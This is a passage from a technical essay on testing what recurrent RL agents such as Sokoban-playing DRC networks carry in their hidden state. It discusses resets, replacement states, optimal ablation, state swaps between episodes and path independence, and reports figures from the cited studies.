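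Two checks support the labels. The first used a linear regression to predict each channel's activations from five features of the visible board, such as boxes and empty targets, and twelve features of what the agent would do next or later. For the channels about box movements, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% when the regression used only the visible features. These channels therefore contain much information about the future that a linear readout of the board does not capture.

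In a second, causal check, Taufeeque and colleagues rewrote channels according to their labels on 10,000 steps to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. This succeeded 86% of the time with the box-movement channels but only 53% of the time with the agent-movement channels. They attribute the lower rate to the agent-movement channels having an effect only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

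For the reset itself, they ran the network from a zero state on the previous observation and copied the result into the chosen channels. Write $m$ for a mask that is 1 in those channels and 0 elsewhere. The network then computes

$$s_t = g\big(m \odot g(0, x_{t-1}) + (1 - m) \odot s_{t-1},\; x_t\big).$$

This is gentler than setting the channels to zero, because they start each step with one step's worth of computation already in them. It amounts to a window of $w = 2$ for part of the state, and the channels lose anything that takes longer to build up. Taufeeque and colleagues don't explicitly say that they repeated this at every step, but the size of the losses would be hard to explain otherwise.

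| Channels reset | Number | Fall in solve rate | Implied solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 76.6% |
| All non-path channels | 37 | 10.5% | about 69% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% | about 45% |
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | about 32% |

The last column assumes the drops are relative to the intact agent's solve rate on medium levels. The paper describes them as percentage drops compared with the original network, which could also mean percentage points. However, it reports a 100% drop for the agent that solved no levels without $h$, and an agent that starts at 76.6% can't lose 100 percentage points. If the drops were in percentage points, the last three solve rates would be about 66%, 35% and 19%.

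The random selection is the important control because the path channels outnumber the others by 59 to 37, and resetting more channels might do more damage whatever they contain. When equal numbers were reset, resetting path channels still did about four times as much damage. This is good evidence that the content matters, though it would be stronger with many random selections instead of the one reported. The results also come from a single network; Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four others that they trained from different random starting points, but report no resets for those.

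It is also unclear whether the intervention replaced the cell state $c$ as well as $h$. The paper says only that the new values come from "the hidden state", a term it uses sometimes for $h$ and sometimes for both. If the intervention left $c$ in place, part of the plan could have survived there, and the table would understate the dependence on the path channels.

Partial resets tend to underestimate the importance of the channels they reset, because the untouched channels can refill them. For example, one channel for the agent's downward moves copies its contents from a channel for downward pushes, shifted by a square. Resetting only the copy would have almost no effect, because the network would recreate it on the next tick. Such copying may explain why resetting the last 22 path channels added only about 16 points to the loss, when resetting the first 37 had caused a loss of 41 points.

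The agent without its path channels also illustrates the difference between an agent relying on carried state and a task requiring it. It solves about 32% of medium levels, while the ResNet solves 59% with no carried state. Reaching 59% therefore doesn't require carried state, but the DRC(3,3) relies on it because it learned to spread its planning over several steps.

### What follows from a large drop

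A large drop in performance shows that the agent relies on something carried across steps, but not whether that is memory or computation. An agent that had stored the colour of the lamp in 59 channels would also have shown a large drop.

Sokoban is fully observable, so the agent could have recomputed from the board any useful content that the reset removed, except a count of the steps. That content was therefore cached computation. This conclusion doesn't depend on labeling the channels, but the labels help identify the kind of computation. The losses that hurt performance are in channels that represent future moves, so most of what the agent caches is probably a plan rather than, say, an encoding of the walls.

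The labels alone could not have ruled out memory, because all seventeen features in the regression describe the present board or the future. A channel that held both a plan and some record of earlier boards would have received the same label.

The channel-by-channel notes by Taufeeque and colleagues contain signs of such a record. One path channel grows steadily more active at the squares of the outer wall as the episode goes on, and they take this to be tracking time. In another, a single square stays constant for the first half of the episode and then rises, which they think may reflect either the number of steps or the expected reward. If these channels act as a clock, resetting the 59 path channels erased a little genuine memory along with the plan. That loss probably explains little of the 57.6% fall, because a player who has lost count of the steps can still push boxes sensibly. Resetting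 only those two channels would show how much it explains.

A drop in the average can also hide levels where the reset helps. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to a target, 13 and 7 squares long. They wrote both routes into the agent's starting state, each two squares short of completion, and the agent chose the longer one. When it starts from an empty state, it usually finds the shorter route because that one connects first, so a reset would probably have improved its play. Reporting both the levels gained and the levels lost with a reset shows how often a carried plan makes the agent stick with a bad choice.

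### What does not follow from a small drop

If resetting part of the state barely lowers performance, the agent may still be using that part all the time and rebuilding it within one step. For example, eight channels mark targets, boxes and the agent, and the network can refill them from the image almost at once. They are among the 37 channels whose reset lowered the solve rate by only 10.5%. But when Taufeeque and colleagues ablated one of the eight, something changed on 18 of the 20 levels they looked at, and they describe it in their notes as a very important feature. The agent therefore needs what is in that channel but doesn't need to carry it from one step to the next.

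The same caution applies to whole agents. On an easy level, a DRC(3,3) may find its entire route in the first nine layers, keep it in its state and follow it. After a reset it would find the route again just as fast, so the solve rate would hardly change. Only harder levels would show what the state is for, because one step is too short to redo the computation on them. This is one reason to test on the medium set, even though the way its levels were selected exaggerates how much a carried state matters.

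An experimenter who finds a small drop can make rebuilding harder by giving the network fewer ticks per step, or look for longer plans on larger boards. In a task with something to remember, comparing results with the lamp dark and lit is a better check. If the intact agent chooses the right exit with the lamp dark, and the reset does not make it do worse, the agent did not need the reset part of its state to remember the colour. Either the colour was in the part that the experimenter did not reset, or the agent had a record of it outside the network.

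## What to put in place of the removed state

A recurrent network has to start each step from some state, so a reset that removes the old state must also supply a new one. The main objection to any reset experiment is that a drop in performance may come from the new state. The network may never have been in such a state during training, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the information the reset removed.

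Many recurrent agents, for example, start every episode with a state of zero, so that state is familiar, but only in combination with a first observation. In the corridor, the lamp is normally always lit when the state is zero. If an experimenter zeroes the state halfway along, the network receives a zero state with a dark corridor instead, and the agent might walk on or turn back towards the entrance. The mismatch is milder in Sokoban, because a half-finished level could have been a starting position.

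### Losing information and gaining false information

Replacing part of a network's activity can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Deletion, which reset experiments are supposed to measure, removes information that the network was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat its input as a different one, or may conflict so badly with the rest of its activity that later results become incoherent.

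In the earlier corridor example, the intact agent turned correctly with probability 0.98, and losing its state left it at chance, a divergence of about 0.60. Suppose its state is instead replaced with one from a randomly chosen other episode. Half of these states contain the right colour and change nothing. The other half contain the wrong colour, and the agent takes the wrong turn with probability 0.98. The agent still succeeds half the time, but the average divergence is about 1.87, three times as large. Both replacements delete the colour, and the additional divergence comes from the false colour in half of the episodes.

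### What each replacement removes and leaves

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything from earlier steps | Usually a sign that the episode has just begun |
| The usual or learned initial state | Everything from earlier steps | A sign that the episode has just begun |
| Average over all steps | Everything about this episode | What is typical of episodes in general |
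| Average at the same time step | Everything about this episode except the time | The time and the typical progress by then |
| State from another episode at the same time step | Everything about this episode except the time | The time, and the other episode's walls, plans and memories |
| State recomputed from the last $w$ observations | Older observations, and computation that needs more than $w$ steps | Whatever the network can work out from the last $w$ observations |

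In many agents, the initial state is zero. Some networks learn their initial state during training, and for these the learned state is the better choice because zero is out of distribution even at the start of an episode. Either way, the agent may behave as it does at the start of a level. A DRC might pause again for a few steps, which would take time but help it find a new plan.

The average state contains nothing specific to the episode, but it can still distort the network's computation. A DRC's path channels, averaged over many levels, would be faintly active on most of the board, as if the agent had a weak plan to push boxes everywhere.

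A state from another episode is one that the network really produced, and taking it from the same time step keeps any internal clock roughly right. Its weakness is false detail. The agent receives a plan for a different maze, and it may lose several steps in discarding that plan. (Experimenters can also choose the other episode deliberately, to find out what information its state transfers.)

Resetting only part of the state creates another problem, because mixing parts of two ordinary states can produce an abnormal one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their simplest case, the ordinary states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. A mixture that takes its first coordinate from a state at $(r, 0)$ and its second from a state at $(0, r)$ lies at $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc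 because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Making every possible mixture produces abnormal states for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. An experimenter who replaces some channels with values from another episode, or replaces $c$ and keeps $h$, can therefore create an abnormal state even if every value comes from an ordinary one.

### Rebuilding the state from recent observations

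Researchers training recurrent agents faced a similar choice before anyone applied resets to planning agents. Many training methods keep past experience in a replay buffer and train the network on short stretches of it. A stretch that begins in the middle of an episode needs an initial hidden state. The network could compute one by processing the whole episode from its first observation, but *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) notes that this can be infeasible for long episodes.

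*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the R2D2 agent, proposed two ways to obtain a starting state with less computation. One is to store the hidden state that the agent had at the time. The other is burn-in, in which the network first runs over some of the preceding observations without learning from them. Stored states go stale because the network's parameters keep changing, and the updated network would have produced a different state from the same observations.

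Later work has disagreed about how much staleness matters. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) combined stored states with a much longer burn-in and much shorter training stretches than R2D2 used, to reduce errors from stale states. Pleines and colleagues recomputed the hidden states before each pass over the training data and found no notable improvement, although Ndousse had reported a benefit in 2020. This may be because they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects fresh experience in every round, and made only three or four passes over it, so their stored states had little time to go stale.

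Staleness doesn't affect a reset experiment, because the network's parameters no longer change. A state recorded from the intact agent is exactly the state the network would produce again. In the 2023 set-up, burn-in starts from a stored state. If a reset experiment reused that training code with the same observations, burn-in would end in the intact agent's own state and the reset would remove nothing, so the rebuilding has to start from a blank state.

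The last $w$ observations can also reveal the agent's plan. If the agent has been walking left for five steps, a window of five observations shows that movement, and the network may infer the plan from it. The experimenter can check for this by giving the network $w$ copies of the latest observation instead. This allows as much computation but hides the movement, though a long run of identical observations may be unfamiliar to the network.

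For agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value, the KL divergence is of little use, since it is zero when the two choices agree and infinite when they differ. A comparison of the estimated values themselves is more informative. Write $Q(s, a)$ for the network's estimate of the future reward from action $a$ in state $s$. The average relative error after rebuilding from $w$ observations is

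$$E_w = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\max_a \left| Q(\tilde s_t^{(w)}, a) - Q(s_t, a) \right|}{\max_a \left| Q(s_t, a) \right|} \right].$$

If $E_w$ falls towards zero as $w$ grows, the rebuilt state becomes as good as the original for choosing actions. A small error can still change the choice when two actions are nearly tied, so it is also worth reporting the share of steps on which the preferred action changes.

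Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, define Effective Remembrance as the distance between a model's predictions from a whole text $x_{0:T}$ and its predictions from the recent part alone:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = d\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T}),\; q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})\big).$$

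Here $q$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of one), and $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. On texts four times as long as those in training, the predictions of a model with 1.3 billion parameters depended heavily on the first tokens. The model predicted badly at that length, and its dependence on distant tokens was part of the problem. A large difference between an agent's behaviour with its full history and with a short window is therefore not evidence that the older history is useful. The experimenter also has to check whether the agent performs better with the full history or the short window.

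### States that training never reached

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's main experiments test directly whether unfamiliar states make recurrent networks fail. They used Mamba-2, a family of recurrent language models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, always from a zero state. On longer texts, the models' predictions deteriorated and the magnitude of the state kept growing. In a small model, the state's standard deviation was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Their explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis, is that the models had adapted too closely to the states that arise early in a text.

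To test it, they trained three models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with a different kind of starting state in each condition.

| Starting state during further training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better on long texts | No improvement | No improvement |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still failed |
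| The final state of another text | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The fitted noise matched the average and spread of real states, but each number was independent of the others, which was not realistic enough for the largest model. The experiment changed how language models were trained instead of resetting them during a test, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Still, it suggests that a replacement has to reproduce the relationships between the numbers in a state, which favours real states from other episodes over any artificial state built from averages.

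Long training seems to make the problem worse. An 85-million-parameter model failed on long texts only after training on more than 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. A DRC might be similarly specialised to the states it usually encounters, but this needs testing.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. When Buitrago Ruiz and Gu started their models from the final states of other texts, they still used a zero state 10% of the time so that the models would stay good at texts with no earlier context. An experimenter could likewise train an agent a little further with occasional mid-episode resets, until a zero state is no longer unusual at that point. But the agent may then learn to rely less on its state. If a reset still hurts performance after this training, that is stronger evidence that the agent needs the information, but the drop may understate how much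 the original agent relied on it.

### Fitting the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson take a different approach, which is to search for the constant that does the least damage. Applied to a hidden state, their method, optimal ablation, chooses

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \ell(r), \qquad \ell(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \pi(\cdot \mid g(s_{t-1}, x_t)) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid g(r, x_t)) \big) \right],$$

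where the average runs over steps from many episodes. The experimenter starts from the average state and improves it by gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but with the network's parameters fixed.

No replacement that is independent of the episode can do better on this measure. Suppose that the experimenter draws the replacement $R$ at random, without regard to the episode. Its expected loss is the average of $\ell(R)$ over the draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum $\ell(r^*)$. Since every such replacement deletes all the information about the episode, any loss beyond $\ell(r^*)$ must come from spoofing. (A state from the same time step of another episode reveals the time, so the proof doesn't cover it. Fitting a separate constant for each time step would make the comparison fair.)

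The excess can be large. Li and Janson measured it in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They replaced single components of the network with different values and compared the damage. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the component's average, and 17.7% as much as its value from another randomly chosen sentence. By their argument, nearly nine tenths of the typical damage from zero was due to the zero itself.

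Real values from other sentences generally did more harm than the average value, even though the component had produced each of them. This fits the corridor example, where an ordinary state can still contain the wrong colour. Real states worked best for Mamba-2, but training from another text's state teaches a model to cope with irrelevant context, whereas Li and Janson's model had no chance to adapt. Neither result shows which replacement is best for a planning agent.

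Researchers who study language models tend to consider zero a poor replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to reduce a model to the components needed for one task. When it replaced the removed components with zeros, it had to keep more of the network to maintain good performance. Zero is probably less harmful as an agent's hidden state, because the agent starts each episode from zeros, while the layers of a language model never do.

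Optimal ablation also has limits in a recurrent agent. A DRC's state is large enough that the constant can overfit the levels used to fit it, so the experimenter should test it on other levels. The method minimises the change in the next action, which may not maximise the solve rate. The optimal constant may also still give the network some false information, if every possible state implies something about the episode. The loss under $r^*$ should be treated as an upper estimate of the harm from deletion.

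### Checking whether the replacement did the damage

The simplest check is to repeat the experiment with several replacements. Suppose the solve rate falls by 40 points with a zero state, 45 with the average state and 42 with a real state from another episode. These states are abnormal in different ways, so it would be a coincidence if their abnormality caused nearly the same loss each time. If the real state lowers the rate by only 8 points, most of the loss with the zero state probably isn't caused by missing information about the episode. The zero state could be disrupting the network because it is unfamiliar, or the real state could have preserved something useful, such as the time. Similar losses aren't conclusive either, because all three replacements could disrupt the network equally badly.

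A second check is to measure how far the altered state lies from ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues did this for three common methods of altering language models. In each case, the altered states differed from the natural ones by more than natural states differed among themselves. A common measure for a single state is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(\tilde s) = \sqrt{(\tilde s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde s - \mu)},$$

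where $\mu$ is the mean of the ordinary states and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. It allows for the fact that some directions vary more than others. But the average state has a distance of exactly zero, so by this measure it is the most ordinary state possible, even if the network never produces anything like it. The distance to the nearest recorded state avoids this error.

Even a good distance measure can't show whether a departure from ordinary states matters. Grant and colleagues point out that a state may differ from ordinary ones only in ways that the rest of the network ignores, which is harmless for most purposes. Other departures can be harmful because they activate what the paper calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs. In a small network that they built by hand, an intervention changed the output from one class to another, as intended,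 but in one of two cases the new output came entirely from a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input. An agent that plays normally after a reset could similarly be relying on an abnormal pathway, so a reset that causes only a small drop in performance needs checking too.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from ordinary states can identify such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which alterations had produced the expected answer by the wrong route. They scored each distance measure by the probability that it ranks a wrong-route success above a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. The distance to the nearest ordinary state and a related measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. The wrong-route states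 were often closer to ordinary states than the genuine successes were.

As an alternative, they reran each altered network while keeping the activity of every later unit within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their usual range. On the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every unit stayed in range and only the combination of activities was unusual.

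An experimenter could limit each activation after the reset to the range it has in the intact agent. These limits contain no information about the particular level, so if much of the lost performance returns, abnormal activity caused much of the loss. If it doesn't return, the result is inconclusive, because individually normal activations may still form an unusual combination.

The last check is whether the harm persists after the network has had time to settle. If its state has returned to the ordinary range and it still chooses the wrong exit half the time, the unfamiliar state is no longer a good explanation, and the agent has probably lost its memory of the colour. Rapid recovery is harder to interpret, because the network may have recomputed its plan or only recovered from the disturbance. Comparing puzzles of different difficulty can help, since recomputing a long plan should take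 more steps than recomputing a short one, while recovery from a disturbance should depend less on the plan's length. The two cases can still look alike if the disturbance also slows planning.

Grant and colleagues caution that an alteration may have no effect in one context and change the network's behaviour in another. A replacement that seems harmless in an empty corridor might therefore disrupt the agent's behaviour at the junction. Testing the replacement at several stages of an episode and on different kinds of level makes the experimenter less likely to miss such effects.

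## Swapping hidden states between episodes

A reset shows whether an agent depends on its hidden state, but the drop in performance may look much the same whatever the state contained. To test what the state contains, an experimenter can replace it with one from another episode and predict how the agent's behaviour will change. An agent that receives a plan to go left should go left, whereas if the swap has only disrupted the network, there is no particular reason to expect left over any other wrong move.

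### Inserting the donor's state

The experimenter runs the trained agent through two episodes, the donor and the recipient, and records every observation and state. They then return to step $t$ of the recipient episode, keep its surroundings and observation, and put in the donor's state from the end of step $u-1$:

$$\tilde s_t = g\big(s^{D}_{u-1},\; x^{R}_t\big).$$

Choosing $u = t$ keeps any internal clock roughly right. As with a reset, the swap should happen between environment steps and must include both the cell state $c$ and the output $h$. The experimenter then leaves the state alone, so the recipient's observations can correct it.

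*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a method for studying robot policies that follow written instructions. The experimenter records a layer's activations in one episode and writes them into another at every time step. This can show that the layer controls the robot's actions, but it doesn't test what the policy carries from step to step, because the experimenter replaces the activations each time.

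A recipient can follow the donor without copying the donor's next action. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, scores its swaps against a counterfactual target. If the donor's activations represent an entity $e$ and the recipient is about to apply an operation $r$, the target is $r(e)$, which neither run may have produced on its own. Similarly, if the donor had planned to leave a maze by the north door, the recipient should head for that door from its own position, even if the donor's next move was east.

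In each trial, the recipient then takes the action that fits the donor's information, the action that fits its own, or neither. Only trials in which the first two actions differ can show which information it used. As a control, the state can also come from a donor whose information leads to the same action as the recipient's. Suppose that after swaps with conflicting donors, 80% of actions follow the donor, 8% follow the recipient and 12% fit neither. If 11% also go wrong with agreeing donors, nearly all of the 12% comes from the swap itself and not from the conflict. Disruption is a much weaker explanation for the 80%, since an agent choosing randomly among four moves would match the donor's target only 25% of the time.

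### Which episodes to pair

| Pairing | How the two states can differ | What the swap tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same observation, different histories | Records of the past, progress on a computation, choice of plan | Whether any of these affects behaviour |
| Same level, one hidden fact changed | That fact and whatever the agent worked out from it | Whether the agent gets the fact from its state |
| Different levels | Almost everything | Whether the present observation corrects the state |

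In Sokoban, a player can walk clockwise or anticlockwise around a box and reach the square on its far side in the same number of steps. If the experimenter forces the agent to take each route in a separate episode, the final boards are identical and any step counter has the same value. A full swap is then unnecessary, because a network given the donor's state and an identical observation must produce exactly the donor's action probabilities. Comparing the probabilities recorded in the two episodes gives the same answer. If they differ, the agent's history affects its choice. Because the whole board is visible, the difference is more likely to reflect unfinished computation or a choice of plan than a memory the agent needs.

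A partial swap can show which part of the state is responsible. Experimenters could borrow a design from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), which makes two damaged copies of a target sequence, replacing about half of the positions with random tokens in one copy and the remaining positions in the other. A swap succeeds if the network reproduces the target, which it could not have got from either copy alone. For an agent, one episode could supply the correct exit and the other the correct layout of the maze. If the agent then reaches the exit efficiently, the swapped part must have contained the exit but not the layout.

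Experimenters can isolate one hidden fact by swapping the agent's hidden states between two episodes of the same level that differ only in that fact, such as whether a lamp was red or green. The swap is most useful when the surroundings also carry a trace of the fact, such as the agent's position in a wide corridor. The swapped state then conflicts with the surroundings, and the agent's choice shows which it relies on. Experimenters should still expect the swap to transfer more than that fact, because the agent may already have used it to plan a route.

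When donor and recipient come from different levels, the donor's plan doesn't fit the recipient's board. In a fully observed task, this swap tests whether the network corrects the plan and how long that takes. It is also the pairing most likely to make the network break down, since the network has rarely if ever processed such a mismatch. As with a reset, normal behaviour straight after the swap doesn't show that the agent doesn't use its state.

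### Swaps with the maze in view

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, swapped states between mazes in networks that solve them. These networks are not agents. Each one receives a picture of a whole maze, applies the same block of layers many times, and outputs the best path as another picture. Some of the networks have what Bansal and colleagues call recall, which means they receive the maze again at every iteration, as a DRC receives the observation at every tick. Networks without recall receive the maze only once, and after that it exists only in their activations.

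They trained the networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. In the swap, they replaced a network's activations after 50 iterations with those it had reached after 50 iterations on another maze. In separate tests, they added random noise to the activations or set them to zero. They also trained some networks "progressively", requiring them to complete solutions from their own activations after a random number of iterations. The table gives the best accuracy and, where the networks recovered, the average number of iterations to a solution.

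| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Another maze's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No recall, progressive training | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 100% (23.5) | 100% (35.7) | 96% (35.0) | 97% (33.9) |
| Recall, progressive training | 100% (22.1) | 100% (25.1) | 100% (22.5) | 100% (28.8) |

Networks with and without recall do the same task, but their activations have different roles. A network without recall has no other record of the maze, so its activations serve as observation memory and it cannot recover once they are lost. In a network with recall, the activations hold a solution that the network can work out again. Swapping hidden states in an agent is meant to detect almost exactly this distinction.

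Bansal and colleagues expect a network without recall to solve the donor's maze after the swap, but the 0% accuracy on the recipient's maze could also result from a breakdown. Noise also reduced accuracy to 0%, even though it contains no other maze to solve. Scoring the output against both mazes would distinguish the two outcomes.

The swapped networks' iteration counts must start from the swap, since their averages are below 50. These networks needed about 7 to 10 more iterations than networks starting afresh, so a finished solution to the wrong maze was a worse starting point than no solution.

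Bansal and colleagues also kept the activations and changed the input, which creates the same kind of mismatch between the two. In their task, the network reads a string of 48 bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. After the network had solved a string, they flipped one bit. A flip near the beginning changes almost every later answer, while a flip near the end changes only a few. In networks with recall, recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end. Recomputation predicts this pattern because a later flip leaves fewer answers to redo. Recovery from a general disturbance would not obviously depend on the bit's position.

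### A blind agent's memory in a second agent

Some of the strongest evidence that an agent's state can transfer memory of observations comes from a task in which the agent never sees the walls. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), an LSTM agent moves through virtual copies of real houses towards a goal whose coordinates it knows. Its only other inputs are its position and heading. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it must stop within 0.2 metres of the goal within 2,000 steps. It can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and ending up somewhere unexpected.

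In houses it had never entered, the agent succeeded in 95.1% of episodes. Its path efficiency was 62.9%, on a measure that compares the shortest path's length with the agent's and counts failures as zero. Wijmans and colleagues also ran the window test described earlier, rebuilding the agent's state from only its most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance improved as the window grew to about 1,000 steps.

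For the transfer, they let this agent walk from a starting point to its goal. They then placed a second blind agent at the same starting point, with the same goal, and gave it the first agent's final state:

$$(h_0, c_0)^{\text{second}} = (h_T, c_T)^{\text{first}}.$$

The second agent had the same architecture but was trained separately to navigate with donated states. It reached an efficiency of 85.0%, often taking direct routes where the first agent had followed walls or made detours.

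The experiment had two controls. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory, a state of all zeros. In the other, it received the state of an untrained network that had been led along the first agent's path. The second control matters because even a random recurrent network can preserve a lot of its input. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that a probe could identify a cue from an untrained network's state with scores of 0.94 to 1.00. In the navigation task, the untrained memory was no more useful than the empty one. The trained agent's memory beat both by 13 percentage points in efficiency and 4 in success.

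The 13 points are a better estimate of the memory's contribution than the 22-point difference between the two agents. If the memory added 13 points, the second agent would have scored about 72% with an empty one, nine points more than the first agent. Some of this nine-point gap may be due to the choice of episodes, because a transfer needs an episode in which the first agent arrived. But removing the first agent's failures would raise its efficiency only to about 66%, so the choice of episodes can't explain the whole gap.

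Even so, the result clearly shows observation memory. The second agent had no earlier experience of the house, and its first observation contained nothing about the walls, so it could not work out the layout however long its network ran. The donated state was equally useful for walking back from the goal to the starting point, which suggests that it holds something closer to a map than a list of moves. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw the free floor space from the state. Its drawings overlapped the true floor plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's state.

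Training the second agent on donated states makes it unlikely to fail merely because the states are off-distribution. But it also means the experiment shows that a network can learn to use the information in the state, not how the first agent uses it. The window test partly addresses this limitation, because the first agent itself performed badly without its older observations.

### Swaps in recent agents

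Later studies have transferred states without training a second agent to receive them. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it in a 10 × 10 maze. The agent attempts the same maze repeatedly and keeps its state between attempts. Starting from an empty state, it most often took about 250 steps to settle on an efficient route. Starting with a state from a run that had already settled, it most often took about 50.

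They next used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the state that varied most closely with the shape of the agent's path. Randomising everything except the leading directions left the peak at about 50 steps, while randomising only the leading directions moved it back to about 250. The benefit therefore depended on what was in those directions, not just on starting with an active state. They might contain only the route, or also a general signal to stop exploring. A donor state from another maze would help to separate these possibilities, because a general signal would still stop the exploration even though the agent wouldn't know the right route. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes an injection experiment so similar that the two may not be independent evidence.

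Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, took donor states from other tasks. Their agent is a transformer rather than an ordinary recurrent network. It has direct access to at most the last 32 steps and carries older experience in a summary of four vectors, which it rewrites after every 32 steps. In one of its tasks, it repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door, so remembering where they were saves time. Clearing the summary removed its benefit. Inserting the summary from another task shifted the agent's behaviour towards that task, which general disruption would not explain.

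The timing of the swap also matters because of how this agent stores its past. If an experimenter swaps only the summary midway between two rewrites, the agent still has direct access to its recent steps, which may reveal the true task. Right after a rewrite, the record of recent steps is empty, so the summary is all the agent has carried over.

### Path independence

A swap puts the network in a state that disagrees with what it observes, and the observation may then correct the state over several ticks. To find out how far this correction would go, the experimenter can hold the observation constant and run the network from two different states. Write $f^k(s, i)$ for the result of $k$ ticks from state $s$ with encoded observation $i$. The distance between the two runs is

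$$d_k = \left\| f^k(s, i) - f^k(s', i) \right\|.$$

A network is path independent on an input if it settles to the same result whatever state it started from. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, illustrate this with two rules. Under $z_{k+1} = (z_k + 1)/2$, every starting value approaches 1 and the distance between two runs halves at each step. Under $z_{k+1} = z_k + 1$, the distance never changes, so the result always depends on the starting value. Their definition also covers networks that settle into a repeating cycle. Two runs may then reach the same cycle at different points and stay out of step, so the experimenter should compare each state in one run with states from several neighbouring steps in the other.

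If $d_k$ falls to zero, the states normally differed because computation was unfinished. One state was closer to the answer, or still moving away from a wrong one, and more ticks brought them together. But a fading memory could produce the same curve, so in a task with hidden facts, the experimenter should check whether the agent can still act on the fact after the states have converged.

If $d_k$ levels off above zero, the network is preserving some difference. That difference may not affect behaviour, so tracking the action probabilities as well is useful. If these also remain different, the states contain different stored information or different choices that the network does not change.

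A network that remembers something the observation doesn't show can't be completely path independent. In the dark corridor, the observation hardly changes from one step to the next. If all hidden states converged to the same one there, the agent would soon be in the same state whether the lamp had been red or green, and it would have forgotten the colour. Path independence is therefore desirable only when everything relevant is in view.

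Anil and colleagues studied only problems of the first kind, with networks that are not agents. Their Asymptotic Alignment score uses a swap. They run the network from zero on two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, until it settles at $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. Then they run it on $x_1$ starting from $z_2'$, and on $x_2$ starting from $z_1'$, and call the new results $z_1''$ and $z_2''$. The score is

$$\mathrm{AA} = \tfrac12\left[\cos(z_1'', z_1') + \cos(z_2'', z_2')\right],$$

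where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A score of 1 means that starting from the other input's solution made no difference to the direction of the final state. To check that the score doesn't miss unusual cases, they also searched for the starting state that would lead the network furthest astray.

| Network and task | AA score | Accuracy | AA from the worst start found | Accuracy from that start |
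|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path dependent, 13 × 13 mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path independent, 13 × 13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path dependent, 64-bit strings | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path independent, 64-bit strings | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The string task is the same odd-or-even problem that Bansal and colleagues used. The path-dependent maze network solved 87% of mazes from its usual starting state, so good performance alone doesn't show that a network will recover from an unusual state.

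Anil and colleagues found that this kind of path independence requires a network to apply the same layers and receive the input at every iteration. A DRC does both, but this doesn't guarantee path independence, since the path-dependent networks did both too. The researchers also retrained 12 of the string networks with random noise as the starting state for half of the examples, and the networks became more path independent and more accurate. Penalising path independence during training had the opposite effect.

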